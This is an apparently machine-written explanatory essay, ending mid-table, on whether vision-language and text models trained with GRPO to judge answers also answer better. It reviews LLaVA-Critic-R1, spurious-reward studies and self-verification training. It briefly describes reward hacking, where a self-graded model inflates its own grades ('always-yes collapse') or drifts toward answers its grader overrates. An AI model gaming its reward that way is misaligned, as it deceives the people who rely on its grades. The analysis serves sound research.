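# Can a model trained to judge answers be used to produce them without becoming a worse judge?

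## What are a critic and a policy, and what would it mean to lose judgement quality?

A language model writes text in response to a prompt, and a vision-language model does the same for prompts that include images. Developers also use these models to evaluate model-written answers. A model used to produce answers is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards for what it does. A model used to evaluate answers is called a critic. It may give a score, a preference between two answers, or a verdict on one. A critic that decides whether a single answer is correct, or meets some stated requirement, is called a verifier.

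Developers usually train policies and critics separately. In *LLaVA-Critic-R1*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) say that critics are used to supply the reward while a policy is in training and, afterwards, to pick the best of several of the policy's answers. Neither use involves the critic answering questions itself. Wang and colleagues trained a vision-language model only to judge, then had it answer questions, and it answered better than the model they had started from. If that result holds up, one set of weights (the numbers that training adjusts and that determine a model's behaviour) could do both jobs. It is less clear how well the model would then judge.

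### Critics that can write and critics that cannot

The standard critic for language models, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes step by step, starts out as a language model. The network reads a question and an answer and arrives at a hidden state, a long list of numbers that encodes the text up to its last token (a token is a word or a piece of one). A small extra layer, the scalar head, turns this list into a single score $r$. The training data are pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the preferred one. The method treats the probability that a person prefers answer $y_c$ to answer $y_r$ as a function of the difference between their scores:

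$$P(y_c \succ y_r) = \sigma\big(r(y_c) - r(y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance of being preferred, and a lead of three points to a 95% chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities, so a score of 4 means little without another score to compare it with.

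Such a critic cannot write an answer. An ordinary language model writes by multiplying the hidden state by a matrix with one row for each token in its vocabulary, which gives a probability for each possible next token. According to *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting reward models (critics that supply a training reward), these models have a single-row head in place of that matrix. The network retains what it has learned about images and language, but it can only output a number. Lambert describes a mixed design from 2021, in which verifiers for school mathematics were trained both to score through a scalar head and to write text normally, but this practice did not become standard.

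A generative critic keeps the vocabulary and gives its judgement in words. The developer puts the instructions, the question and the two answers into the prompt, and the model writes that A or B is better. *GRAM* (2025) describes the simplest version, in which training raises the probability of the correct label as the next token, as it would for any other text. When a number is needed, *Reward Auditor* (2025) takes it from the log probability the model assigns to the verdict token. More recent generative critics write an analysis of each answer before the verdict, and *RRC* (2026) cites several studies in which this improved their judgements.

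A generative critic is still a complete language model, so anyone can ask it a question instead of giving it an answer to judge. But Lambert notes that generative critics tend to score lower than scalar critics on tests of judging, so a developer who wants one model for both jobs may start with a somewhat weaker judge.

### Imitation, reward and GRPO

Training can change a model's weights by showing it finished outputs or by rewarding outputs of its own. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects prompts with good outputs and raises the probability of each token in those outputs. *DeepSeekMath*, a 2024 paper on training language models in mathematics, puts this and several other methods into one formula. For a question $q$ and an output $o$ of $|o|$ tokens, the weights move in the direction

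$$\frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{t} GC \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model's probability for the next token and $GC$ is a coefficient that sets how hard to push and which way. In supervised fine-tuning the coefficient is always 1, so every token in the example becomes more likely and nothing becomes less likely except by displacement. In reinforcement learning the model produces the outputs itself, and the coefficient depends on how good they were.

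Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2024) used supervised fine-tuning to train *LLaVA-Critic*, the first open vision-language critic meant for general evaluation. Their training data contained 113,000 judgements over 46,000 images. About 73,000 score a single answer and about 40,000 compare two. GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, wrote the scores for single answers and the reasons in both sets. They trained LLaVA-OneVision, an existing open model with versions of 7 and 72 billion parameters, to reproduce both the judgements and the reasons. The correlation between the smaller model's scores and GPT-4o's rose from 0.364 to 0.732, which measures how well it learned to imitate GPT-4o. In a separate test, agreement with human preferences also rose, from 64.0% to 72.2% of pairs without ties. Xiong and colleagues used the trained critic to grade other models and to supply them with rewards. They tested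 its ordinary answers only to check whether the training had made them worse.

In reinforcement learning, a verifiable reward is one computed by a fixed rule, such as one that checks whether the model's final answer matches a stored label. A critic can also learn this way, earning a reward when its verdict matches a known preference. The *Infinity-Parser2 Technical Report* (2026) claims that such rewards reflect genuine task quality, while a learned reward is only a proxy. That is reasonable when the label is a fact, but preference labels are often opinions. Of the 40,000 comparisons in the LLaVA-Critic data, about 25,000 rest on ratings by GPT-4V, an earlier OpenAI model, and the others on human choices or corrections. Checking a critic's verdict against such a label doesn't establish that the label is right.

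The usual algorithm in this line of work is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Older methods train a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward an unfinished output will earn. (Reinforcement learning researchers call this network a critic as well. When *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) describes GRPO as working without a learned critic, it means the value model and has nothing to do with judging answers.) GRPO replaces the prediction with a comparison. The model produces a group of $G$ outputs for the same prompt, each output $i$ receives a reward $r_i$, and its advantage is

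$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}, \qquad \bar r = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j} r_j, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j}(r_j-\bar r)^2}$$

Suppose a critic compares the same two answers eight times, and six of its verdicts match the label. With a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct verdict has an advantage of (1 − 0.75)/0.433, or +0.58, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.75)/0.433, or −1.73. Training therefore makes the text of the six correct outputs more likely and the text of the two wrong ones less likely, and each wrong output has three times the weight of each correct one. If only two of the eight verdicts were right, each correct one would have an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the critic learns nothing from the group.

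Every token of an output has the same advantage, so the update reinforces the reasoning that led to a correct verdict along with the verdict. GRPO limits how much the model changes in two ways. The first, clipping, uses the ratio of each token's probability under the new weights to its probability under the weights that produced the sample. Once this ratio has moved a set distance in the rewarded direction, moving it further doesn't increase the objective. The second is a penalty on the divergence between the model and a fixed reference copy, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

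The algorithm does not depend on where the reward comes from. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used a learned reward model, and accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The reward could also be another model's score, the model's own verdict, or whether the answer matches a label.

### Three ways to turn a critic into a policy

The least invasive way to get answers from a critic is to prompt it for them without changing its weights. Its judgement cannot change, because the same weights give the same probabilities for the same judging prompt. Only the quality of its answers is uncertain, and a fair test compares them with answers from the same model before it was trained to judge.

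A developer who wants better answers can train the critic further as a policy, rewarding it for answering questions correctly. This puts its judgement at risk, because each update changes weights that also produce verdicts, while the reward depends only on answers. The divergence penalty offers limited protection, since GRPO computes it on outputs to the training questions. If none of those questions involves judging an answer, the penalty does not directly limit changes to the model's verdicts. The model may forget how to judge, and a developer who tracks only its answers would not notice.

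The third option is to have the model answer a question, grade its own answer, and use the grade as the reward for training. Training can then raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the grades more generous. At worst, the model comes to approve nearly everything it writes, a failure known as always-yes collapse.

Whether judgement quality is lost depends largely on whether the grader changes during training. If the grader is a frozen copy of the critic, its standard stays fixed, but the policy may still drift towards answers that the copy overrates. *DeepSeekMath* describes a related problem, that an old reward model may no longer be adequate once the policy has changed, and describes retraining the reward model on the policy's new outputs with 10% of older data mixed in. If the grader shares the policy's current weights, each update that changes the answers can also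 change the grading, even when nobody intended to train the grader.

### Four measures of judgement

Whether a critic has become worse depends on what we require of it. The most common measure is accuracy on a reward benchmark, a test set of answers with known preferences. The first of these for language models was RewardBench, and Lambert lists several for models that handle images, including VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench. A critic that guesses between two answers scores 50%. Small choices in scoring can change the results considerably. On one set of human preferences, the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-Critic was right 72.2% of the time when Xiong and colleagues left out ties and 59.6% when they counted them, so a difference of a few points between papers may be due to different scoring methods.

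A model's accuracy in judging its own answers can differ greatly from its accuracy in judging other answers. It determines how well self-critique selection works, where a model samples many answers and then chooses one. Critic training seldom resembles this task. Half of LLaVA-Critic's comparisons are 20,000 pairs of answers from different models, and Xiong and colleagues included only pairs with a clear gap in rated quality. A model's repeated attempts at one question are likely to be closer in quality and to share mistakes. Wang and colleagues found that their critic often failed to pick out a correct answer among its own attempts, and that reward benchmarks did not reveal this weakness.

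One can also measure how useful a critic is as a training reward by training a policy on its judgements and testing the policy. Xiong and colleagues did this with direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-OneVision generated five answers to each question, a judge compared them in all twenty ordered pairs, and the best and worst became a training pair. They ran three rounds with LLaVA-Critic as the judge and, separately, three rounds with the original LLaVA-OneVision judging its own answers.

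| Test of the resulting policy | Before training | Original model as judge | LLaVA-Critic as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-in-the-Wild (visual chat) | 90.7 | 98.6 | 100.3 |
| LLaVA-Wilder (visual chat) | 67.8 | 70.9 | 71.6 |
| WildVision-Bench (visual chat) | 54.0 | 66.6 | 67.3 |
| LiveBench (recent news) | 77.1 | 84.0 | 84.5 |
| Video Detailed Captioning | 3.75 | 3.77 | 3.87 |
| MMHal-Bench (hallucination, higher is better) | 3.19 | 3.79 | 3.91 |

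Training on LLaVA-Critic's judgements produced larger gains than training on the untrained judge's on all six tests, but on five of them the untrained judge delivered more than 80% of LLaVA-Critic's gain. It did so despite choosing correctly in only 55.0% of pairs without ties on a benchmark of human preferences, against 68.9% for LLaVA-Critic. Averaging over twenty comparisons and keeping only the extremes probably removes much of a weak judge's noise. The test scores call for some caution, because most of the tests use GPT models as graders and LLaVA-Critic learned from a GPT model. Still, losing a few points on a reward benchmark need not make a critic a much worse source of reward.

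The last measure is how independent the verifier's errors are from the policy's, and overall accuracy can be misleading about this. Suppose a policy answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and a verifier judges 80 of those answers correctly. If their errors are unrelated, the verifier approves 64 of the correct answers and 4 of the wrong ones, so 94% of what it approves is correct. If the verifier errs exactly where the policy does, it approves all 80 correct answers and all 20 wrong ones, so it filters out nothing even though its accuracy is still 80%. A model that judges its own answers is the most likely to have this problem, because it may misread a chart the same way when answering and when judging. A benchmark built from other models' answers does not test for this overlap.

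### Reasons to expect gain and reasons to expect loss

Judging and answering draw on the same knowledge. A model has to recognize what a photograph shows both to decide which of two captions fits it and to write a caption itself. Xiong and colleagues therefore started from a model with strong visual skills, and treated evaluation as a further ability closely tied to them. By this reasoning, practice at either task should help with the other.

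But a critic is rewarded for judging text that somebody else has supplied, and a policy for composing an answer. When both jobs share the same weights, training on only one may make the model worse at the other without revealing the loss. LLaVA-Critic's ordinary answers showed mixed results after its training in judgement. The smaller model improved on MMHal-Bench, from 3.19 to 3.45, and slightly on most of the chat tests, but fell from 61.7 to 58.9 on MMStar and from 80.8 to 79.3 on MMBench, two broad tests of visual understanding. The larger model also lost one or two points on each of those. Xiong and colleagues describe the original abilities as largely preserved, which is fair but omits this small, consistent loss. In the other direction, Wang and colleagues report that training vision-language models to answer made them markedly worse judges.

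Learning one skill can help a model learn a second, and learning the second can then damage the first. *DeepSeekMath* shows this with programming and mathematics, rather than judging and answering, in a model of 1.3 billion parameters trained first on computer code and then on mathematics. The model solved 21.9% of a set of school mathematics problems, against 19.1% for one trained on general text before the mathematics. On HumanEval, a test of writing short programs, its score rose from 12.2% to 25.0% after the code training, then fell back to 12.2% after the mathematics training. Researchers call this kind of loss catastrophic forgetting. Training on code and mathematics mixed together avoided it, with a HumanEval score of 29.3%, but the share of school problems solved without programming tools fell to 17.6%.

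## Can a model trained only to judge also give good answers?

LLaVA-Critic-R1 is a good test of whether practice at judging helps with answering, because its training never rewarded the model for answering a question. Wang and colleagues started from the 40,000 paired comparisons in the LLaVA-Critic data and removed GPT's reasons for each preference, along with the five criteria GPT had used to organise them. Each example then contained only an image, a question, two answers from different models, and a label for the better answer. They argued that a model trained on GPT's reasons might merely reproduce GPT's judgements, and that a model without set criteria has to work out for itself how to compare two answers.

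### From preference pairs to a reward

The training prompt contains the image, the question and both answers. The model must say whether the first answer is better, the second is better, or they are equally good. Xiong and colleagues had already found that tied pairs improved their supervised critic, and they thought ties kept it from giving too much weight to minor differences in quality. The model must first reason between opening and closing markers, then put its verdict in a box that a program can find.

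The reward for each output is

$$r = 0.9\,r_{\text{pref}} + 0.1\,r_{\text{format}}$$

where $r_{\text{pref}}$ is 1 if the verdict exactly matches the label and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the output follows the required layout. A well-formatted output therefore earns 1 with the right verdict and 0.1 with the wrong one. What the model writes between the thinking markers has no effect on the reward.

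Format errors can strongly affect training while they last, even though format has a small weight in the reward. GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which removes the difference in scale. Suppose that eight outputs all reach the right verdict and one of them omits the thinking markers. Seven outputs earn 1 and one earns 0.9, so the mean is 0.9875, the standard deviation is 0.033, and the faulty output has an advantage of −2.65. If all eight had followed the layout and one had given the wrong verdict, that output would have had the same advantage. Once the model always follows the layout, outputs differ in reward only through their verdicts.

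Wang and colleagues used this reward with GRPO to train Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, an open vision-language model from Alibaba, without supervised fine-tuning first.

### How well the critic answers

Wang and colleagues then asked the trained critic ordinary questions, again telling it to think first. The table compares its average scores on 22 question-answering benchmarks with those of the original Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, both when answering directly and when told to think first. It also includes a control version of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, which they trained on the same 40,000 pairs with only the format reward, so it received no reward for correct verdicts.

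| Benchmarks | Original, direct | Original, thinking first | Format reward only | LLaVA-Critic-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception and general visual questions (7) | 58.6 | 57.4 | 57.4 | 60.7 |
| Image reasoning (9) | 42.1 | 43.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 |
| Chart understanding (4) | 73.3 | 72.9 | 73.0 | 74.5 |
| Video reasoning (2) | 46.3 | 49.3 | 49.5 | 53.2 |
| All 22, averaged from the individual scores | 53.4 | 53.7 | 54.0 | 56.4 |

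The critic's answers scored higher than the original model's direct answers on 21 of the 22 benchmarks. The exception was a test of simple geometric perception, such as whether two lines cross, where the score fell from 49.3 to 48.2. On MMHal-Bench, which uses a much smaller scale than the others, the score rose only from 3.80 to 3.86. The other gains ranged from 0.2 points on MMBench to 8.5 on MathVision, a set of competition mathematics problems with diagrams, where the score rose from 22.1 to 30.6. On VideoMMMU, which tests what a model learns from lecture videos, it rose from 46.9 to 54.7. The training pairs came from captions of natural images and questions about those images, so the largest gains were on tasks quite unlike the training data.

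Researchers had already trained the same Qwen model to answer questions. On the 22 benchmarks, four of the resulting models average 56.7 (ThinkLite-VL), 55.6 (VL-Rethinker), 54.0 (Vision-R1) and 53.6 (MM-Eureka). LLaVA-Critic-R1 averages 56.4, close to the best of them, although its training included no rewards for answering questions. The comparison may slightly favor LLaVA-Critic-R1, because Wang and colleagues gave every model the prompt they had used to train it, and that prompt may not suit models trained with a different one.

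Wang and colleagues also tested the critic as an agent that operates a computer through its graphical interface. Its success rate rose from 2.7% to 3.5% on OSWorld, a set of desktop tasks, and from 14.0% to 16.3% on Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on live websites. They present the improvement as surprising, but the OSWorld gain is less than one extra task in a hundred. All four models trained to answer questions scored zero on OSWorld, so that training had removed a weak ability that critic training preserved. Critic training didn't restore the ability in ThinkLite-VL, which still scored zero on OSWorld afterward.

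### How large the gain is

The paper's summary gives an average improvement of 5.7% across 26 benchmarks. This is a relative increase, from 54.28 to 57.38, or 3.1 points. The average covers only 24 of the 26 benchmarks, because Wang and colleagues left out the two agent tasks. Two of the 24 are reward benchmarks, which test judging, the skill the training was meant to improve. Scores on these two rose by about 7 points on average, more than twice the overall gain.

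Without the reward benchmarks, the average rises from 53.65 to 56.41, so the quality of the model's answers improves by 2.8 points. The table gives 3.0 points because it uses the original model's individual scores, which average slightly less than the printed total. Either gain is respectable for a model that wasn't trained to answer, but considerably smaller than "5.7%" suggests.

The correction matters more for the other models Wang and colleagues tried, which were two versions of MiMo-VL, a vision-language model from the Chinese company Xiaomi. Xiaomi had trained one by supervised fine-tuning and the other with reinforcement learning as well. Wang and colleagues report relative gains of 2.1% and 2.6%. In both cases the two reward benchmarks account for about two fifths of the total improvement, and the gains on the other 22 are 0.9 and 1.1 points. They highlight a score of 71.9 on MMMU,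 a test of university-level questions with images, as a record for models of this size, but the MiMo-VL model they started from had already scored 70.3.

The paper reports no reward-benchmark scores for Meta's Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, so the model's average needs no correction. That average rose 1.2 points over 20 benchmarks, from 47.17 to 48.39. Over half of the combined gain came from MathVision, which rose from 23.6 to 30.9, and MMMU, which rose from 43.2 to 49.0. The other 18 scores rose by an average of 0.6 points, although three of them fell.

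Critic training therefore improved the average quality of answers in all four of these experiments, but the improvement was large only on Qwen. Wang and colleagues report one score per benchmark and no repeated runs, so it's hard to know how much of a one-point average gain would remain if the training were repeated.

### Better perception, or a habit of thinking first?

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that judging trains perception, because the model has to check each answer against the image and notice invented details. The second is that the format reward strengthens the model's habit of reasoning before it answers, which helps with any multi-step problem.

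Wang and colleagues illustrate better perception with a bar chart of the highest-grossing films in North America in 2018. Asked whether *Avengers: Infinity War* came first, the original Qwen model reasoned in the required format, wrote that no film in the chart had earned more, and answered yes. A critic-trained model also reasoned first, but it correctly read that *Black Panther* had earned more, at 700.06 million dollars against 678.82 million, and answered no. Wang and colleagues chose this example themselves, so it doesn't show how often such improvements happen.

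The format-only control tests the two explanations more systematically. Across the 22 benchmarks, the original model averaged 53.4. It averaged 53.7 when told to think first, 54.0 after training on the format reward alone, and 56.4 after training on the full reward. The thinking habit thus accounts for about a fifth of the gain, and the rest appeared only when the reward also depended on the verdict. On the paper's own average, which includes the reward benchmarks, the control scored 54.72 and the critic 57.38.

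The share of the critic's gain that the format-only control also achieved varied by task. In image reasoning, the control gained 1.8 of the critic's 3.7 points, and in video reasoning 3.2 of 6.9. It gained 4.1 of 4.6 points on MMMU and all 2.8 on ZeroBench, a set of very hard visual puzzles. On the perception benchmarks, thinking first made the model slightly worse, and the full reward more than made up the loss. The critic scored higher than the format-only control by 3.2 points in perception, 1.9 in image reasoning, 1.5 in charts and 3.7 in video. This is roughly what one would expect if judging had improved the model's perception.

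The other base models fit this explanation less well. The MiMo-VL version already trained with reinforcement learning gained 0.1 points on the perception benchmarks, compared with 1.4 in image reasoning and 2.1 in chart understanding. Llama gained 0.5 in perception and 2.0 in image reasoning. If reading a chart also counts as perception, the explanation becomes hard to refute with benchmarks of this kind. Wang and colleagues did not run the format-only control on either model.

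### The same judgements, taught by imitation

LLaVA-Critic learned by copying judgements, and its ordinary answers became slightly worse on two broad tests of visual understanding. Wang and colleagues repeated that kind of training on Qwen-2.5-VL-7B to keep the base model the same. Three versions learned from all 113,000 judgements in the LLaVA-Critic data, along with GPT's reasons, and differed in which parts of the network training could change. A fourth learned from the 40,000 comparisons alone.

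| Training of Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | Average on the 22 answering benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 53.4 |
| Supervised, 113,000 judgements (three versions) | 53.2 to 53.6 |
| Supervised, 40,000 comparisons | 52.8 |
| Supervised on 113,000, then reinforcement learning (three versions) | 54.6 to 55.2 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 56.4 |

Training the model by imitation on 40,000 comparisons lowered the quality of its answers by about half a point, while reinforcement learning on the same comparisons raised it by three. Reinforcement learning also achieved less when it followed imitation. So exposure to the comparisons alone does not explain the gain, and how the model learns from them matters.

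A likely reason is that imitation pushes the model towards GPT's wording, even where the wording has no bearing on the verdict. Reinforcement learning works on the model's own outputs, so the model can become a better judge with less change to how it writes. The supervised averages also combine losses and gains. All four supervised models got worse on the perception and chart benchmarks but improved on video, and their MathVision scores rose from 22.1 to between 28.9 and 31.3. Two of them scored higher than LLaVA-Critic-R1 on MathVision. That benchmark supplied the largest single gain for both Qwen and Llama, but since scores on it rose by more than 6 points under either method, the gain is weak evidence for the merits of reinforcement learning.

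### When training goes on too long

Wang and colleagues also tracked the model's judging and answering abilities during training. For roughly the first 200 steps, scores on the reward benchmarks and on the answering benchmarks rose together. After that, the judging scores fluctuated, while the answering scores peaked around step 350 and had begun to fall when training ended at about step 400. Wang and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible cause of the decline.

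They take the early rise as evidence that better judgement leads directly to better answers. But any two abilities that improve during training will correlate, even if neither affects the other. The model may also have been learning to follow the required format in those early steps, which alone would raise its reasoning scores. The later part of the curve matters more in practice, because a developer who decides when to stop training by watching only the critic's judging scores could continue after its answers have begun to get worse.

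### Would a meaningless reward have done the same?

The most serious doubt about these results comes from work on mathematics and text. In *Spurious Rewards* (June 2025), Shao, Li and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, with a series of increasingly useless rewards. They measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. It started at 49.4%.

| Reward during training | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
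|---|---|
| The answer is correct | 29.1 |
| The answer matches the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| The answer matches a known wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| The answer contains a box, whatever is in it | 13.8 |

A coin toss contains no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned any mathematics from it. Shao and colleagues concluded that the training had brought out an ability the model already had. Before training, the model wrote Python code in 65% of its solutions, though it could not run the code. It was right in 60.9% of those solutions and in 28.0% of the others. After training with any of the weak or meaningless rewards, the share of solutions with code rose to about 90% or more, and accuracy rose with it.

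The effect depended on the model. Qwen2.5-7B, the general-purpose relative of the mathematics model, also improved clearly under every reward except the random one, but for the opposite reason. Nearly all of its gain came from abandoning code. Before training, it wrote code in 92.2% of its solutions, and 39.9% of those were right, compared with 61.5% of its plain-language solutions. Llama and OLMo, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, mostly stayed level or got worse unless the reward was informative. Shao and colleagues therefore warn against testing a training method only on Qwen models.

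Shao and colleagues argue that random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction because of the clipping rule in GRPO. Upward and downward pushes on a token's probability cancel on average as long as the probability stays close to where it started. With a clipping limit of 20%, for example, a token that starts at 10% receives only downward pushes once it rises above 12%, and only upward pushes once it falls below 8%. A token that starts at 90% can never reach its upper limit of 108%, but it can fall below 72%, where it receives only upward pushes. On balance, random rewards therefore strengthen whatever the model was already likely to write. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, in three different ways, accuracy no longer rose reliably.

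Other researchers have disputed this explanation. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, lists two alternatives. One is contamination, meaning the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest in 54.6% of cases, against 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On an uncontaminated test, only correct rewards produced stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also attributes the effect to memorised answers that training makes accessible. The other alternative is the model's strength. On this account, the clipping effect is too small to matter, and a model that is usually right gives few wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce. Shao and colleagues had anticipated that last argument. GRPO compares outputs within a group, so if most of the rewarded answers are correct, most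 of the penalised ones are correct too. *Checking the Checkers* leaves the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models.

All of this could apply to LLaVA-Critic-R1, because it starts from a Qwen2.5 model, is trained with GRPO and improves most on mathematics and reasoning. *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025), which presents another method of training vision-language models, acknowledges that some of these models' gains in mathematics may be effects of this kind.

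### Gains without images

A more direct test for vision-language models is to hide the images during training. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL models with GRPO to answer geometry questions. In some runs they replaced every training image with a plain gray one. They tested all the models with real images. The 3-billion-parameter model, which started at 17.5% accuracy, gained 23.8 points from training with real images and 12.5 points with gray ones. For the 7-billion-parameter model, training with gray images produced 78% of the gain from real ones.

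The models still needed the images at test time. When Ye and colleagues took the test images away as well, no version gained more than 5 points. So a model can become better at answering questions about images without learning anything from images. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026), the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model also improved when its training images were blank or even belonged to other questions.

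This weakens the argument that critic training must have improved perception because scores on visual benchmarks rose. Ye and colleagues tested perception separately by asking the model to find a named point in a plot and read its coordinates. Ordinary training on real images left this ability almost unchanged in the smaller model and raised it by 3.5 points in the larger one. Two longer runs of the smaller model also trained the part of the network that processes images. In those runs, accuracy on geometry questions rose from 17.5% to about 44%, while accuracy at finding points fell from 45.5% to about 41%.

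Reinforcement learning can nevertheless teach a model to use an image if the task can't be solved without it. Ye and colleagues paired plots with questions that describe the target only by a relation, such as the point with the smallest y-coordinate, so the text gives no clue to the answer. Training on these raised the larger model's accuracy on new and more crowded plots from 42.5% to 87.5%. In a comparison after 30 training steps, gray images produced essentially no improvement.

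It's unclear which of these cases judging resembles more. If one answer mentions a dog that isn't in the photograph, a critic has to look at the photograph to find the mistake. But a critic can often guess the preferred answer from its length, fluency or plausibility, and GRPO reinforces a correct guess just as much as a correct judgment based on the photograph.

### Which results answer the objection

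The format-only control shows that the thinking habit alone doesn't explain LLaVA-Critic-R1's gains on Qwen. It is a weak test of the wider objection, because it stops teaching the model anything once every output in a group follows the format. A random reward keeps varying, so it keeps changing the weights. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, a random reward produced a gain of 21.4 points and a format reward 13.8, so a small gain from format alone doesn't limit how much a meaningless reward could add. *SeePhys Pro* (2026), a study of physics questions with images, reports that Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained a further 21.2 points on MMK12, a set of school science and mathematics questions, after it was already earning 90% of the available format reward. It gained 19.1 points when trained without images.

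The comparison with supervised training doesn't help either. It shows that reinforcement learning on these comparisons has an effect that imitation doesn't, but we would expect that if reinforcement learning mainly brings out abilities Qwen already has.

The objection may apply less to LLaVA-Critic-R1 than to the mathematics models. Its judging improved by about 7 points over the original model, compared with about 1 for the format-only control, so it did learn something from the labels. VideoMMMU was first published in January 2025, the same month Alibaba released Qwen-2.5-VL, so contamination is unlikely to explain the gain on that benchmark. The released Qwen-2.5-VL-7B has also had instruction tuning (further training to follow instructions). *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiments with meaningless rewards and found that the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained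 very little from such rewards.

Llama provides the best evidence from another model family. Shao and colleagues found that Llama models seldom benefit from meaningless rewards, so an improvement on Llama suggests that the preference labels contributed something. But the improvement was 1.2 points, and over half of it came from MathVision and MMMU. Supervised training also raised Qwen's scores on those two benchmarks by several points, and format training alone produced most of the MMMU gain. There was no format-only run on Llama, so the thinking habit could explain much of its improvement too.

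MiMo-VL uses Xiaomi's own language model instead of Qwen's, and one of its two versions had already been trained with reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues report that models with such training gain very little from nearly any reward, which makes a spurious gain less likely. But the gain here was only 1.1 points, which could itself count as "very little". Spurious gains can also occur outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 and found that some from the later stages of training also reached high accuracy with random rewards.

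Three further runs on Qwen would separate the remaining explanations, but Wang and colleagues report none of them. Rewarding verdicts at random would show how much of the gain comes from GRPO itself. Shuffling the preference labels among the pairs would keep the same share of ties but remove any connection with the quality of the answers. Training the critic on gray images with the correct labels would test whether it learned to perceive better or only to reason better about text. The ICML version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends baselines with meaningless rewards as a standard check, along with tests on several model families. The gain of nearly 3 points on Qwen is well documented, but how much of it comes from learning to judge will remain uncertain until someone runs these checks for critic training.

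## Does learning to answer improve judging as much as learning to judge improves answering?

LLaVA-Critic-R1 gave better answers after learning only to judge, but that result doesn't show whether learning to answer also improves judging. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, tested both directions on the same text models and mathematics problems. They concluded that learning to judge improves answers, while learning to answer does little to improve judging. The evidence for this conclusion is much stronger in their smaller models than in their largest one.

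### Training on one skill at a time

Chen and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters for 1,000 steps of GRPO, using either policy training or critic training alone. In policy training, the model wrote eight solutions to each of 128 problems per step, and a rule-based checker rewarded the correct ones.

In critic training, the current model also wrote solutions and the checker marked them, but here the marks served only as labels. Chen and colleagues discarded malformed and overlong solutions, and every problem the model had failed on all its attempts. They then chose 128 of the remaining solutions, spread over different problems, half correct and half wrong. The model judged each one eight times and earned a reward when its verdict matched the label. Without the even split, a model that solved 90% of its problems could have earned 90%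 of the reward by approving everything. These models always judged their own latest solutions, unlike LLaVA-Critic-R1, which had learned from a fixed set of other models' answers.

Chen and colleagues then had the models solve problems from six mathematics benchmarks, with 16 attempts at each problem.

| Model | Accuracy, policy training | Accuracy, critic training | Tokens per solution, policy training | Tokens per solution, critic training |
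|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 4,458 | 1,152 |

At 7 billion parameters, the critic-trained model's average score was within half a point of the policy-trained model's, and it used about a quarter of the tokens. The two models differed more on individual benchmarks. The critic-trained model did better on MATH-500 (74.7 against 70.9) and worse on AIME25, a set of competition problems from 2025 (11.7 against 18.1). AIME25 has only 30 problems, so that gap is about two problems, but AIME25 has the same weight in the average as MATH-500, which has 500.

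The comparison omits the models' accuracy before training, so "as good as policy training" could mean that both methods helped a lot or that neither did. A separate test of the 1.5B model gives some idea which. Chen and colleagues had it write many solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer. Across four of the benchmarks, this majority vote was right 23.1% of the time before training, 23.4% after policy training and 25.1% after critic training. Policy training barely improved the vote, so it was easy to match. Majority votes can understate progress, though, because a model may learn to give its most common answer more often without changing which answer that is. Chen and colleagues' training curves show the 1.5B model's accuracy on single answers rising during critic training.

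The missing baseline also makes the result on length harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues suggest that a better judge is better at detecting when its solution needs checking, and so skips pointless checks. But the gap would also appear if policy training had made the solutions longer and critic training had not changed their length. A run with random verdict labels would have been a useful control here too, because all three models belong to the Qwen2.5 family, which can improve at mathematics even under meaningless rewards.

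### How each kind of training affected judgement

Chen and colleagues next had the models judge solutions to the same benchmarks. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

| Model | Judging accuracy before training | After policy training | After critic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6 | 45.9 (+0.4) | 62.3 (+16.7) |
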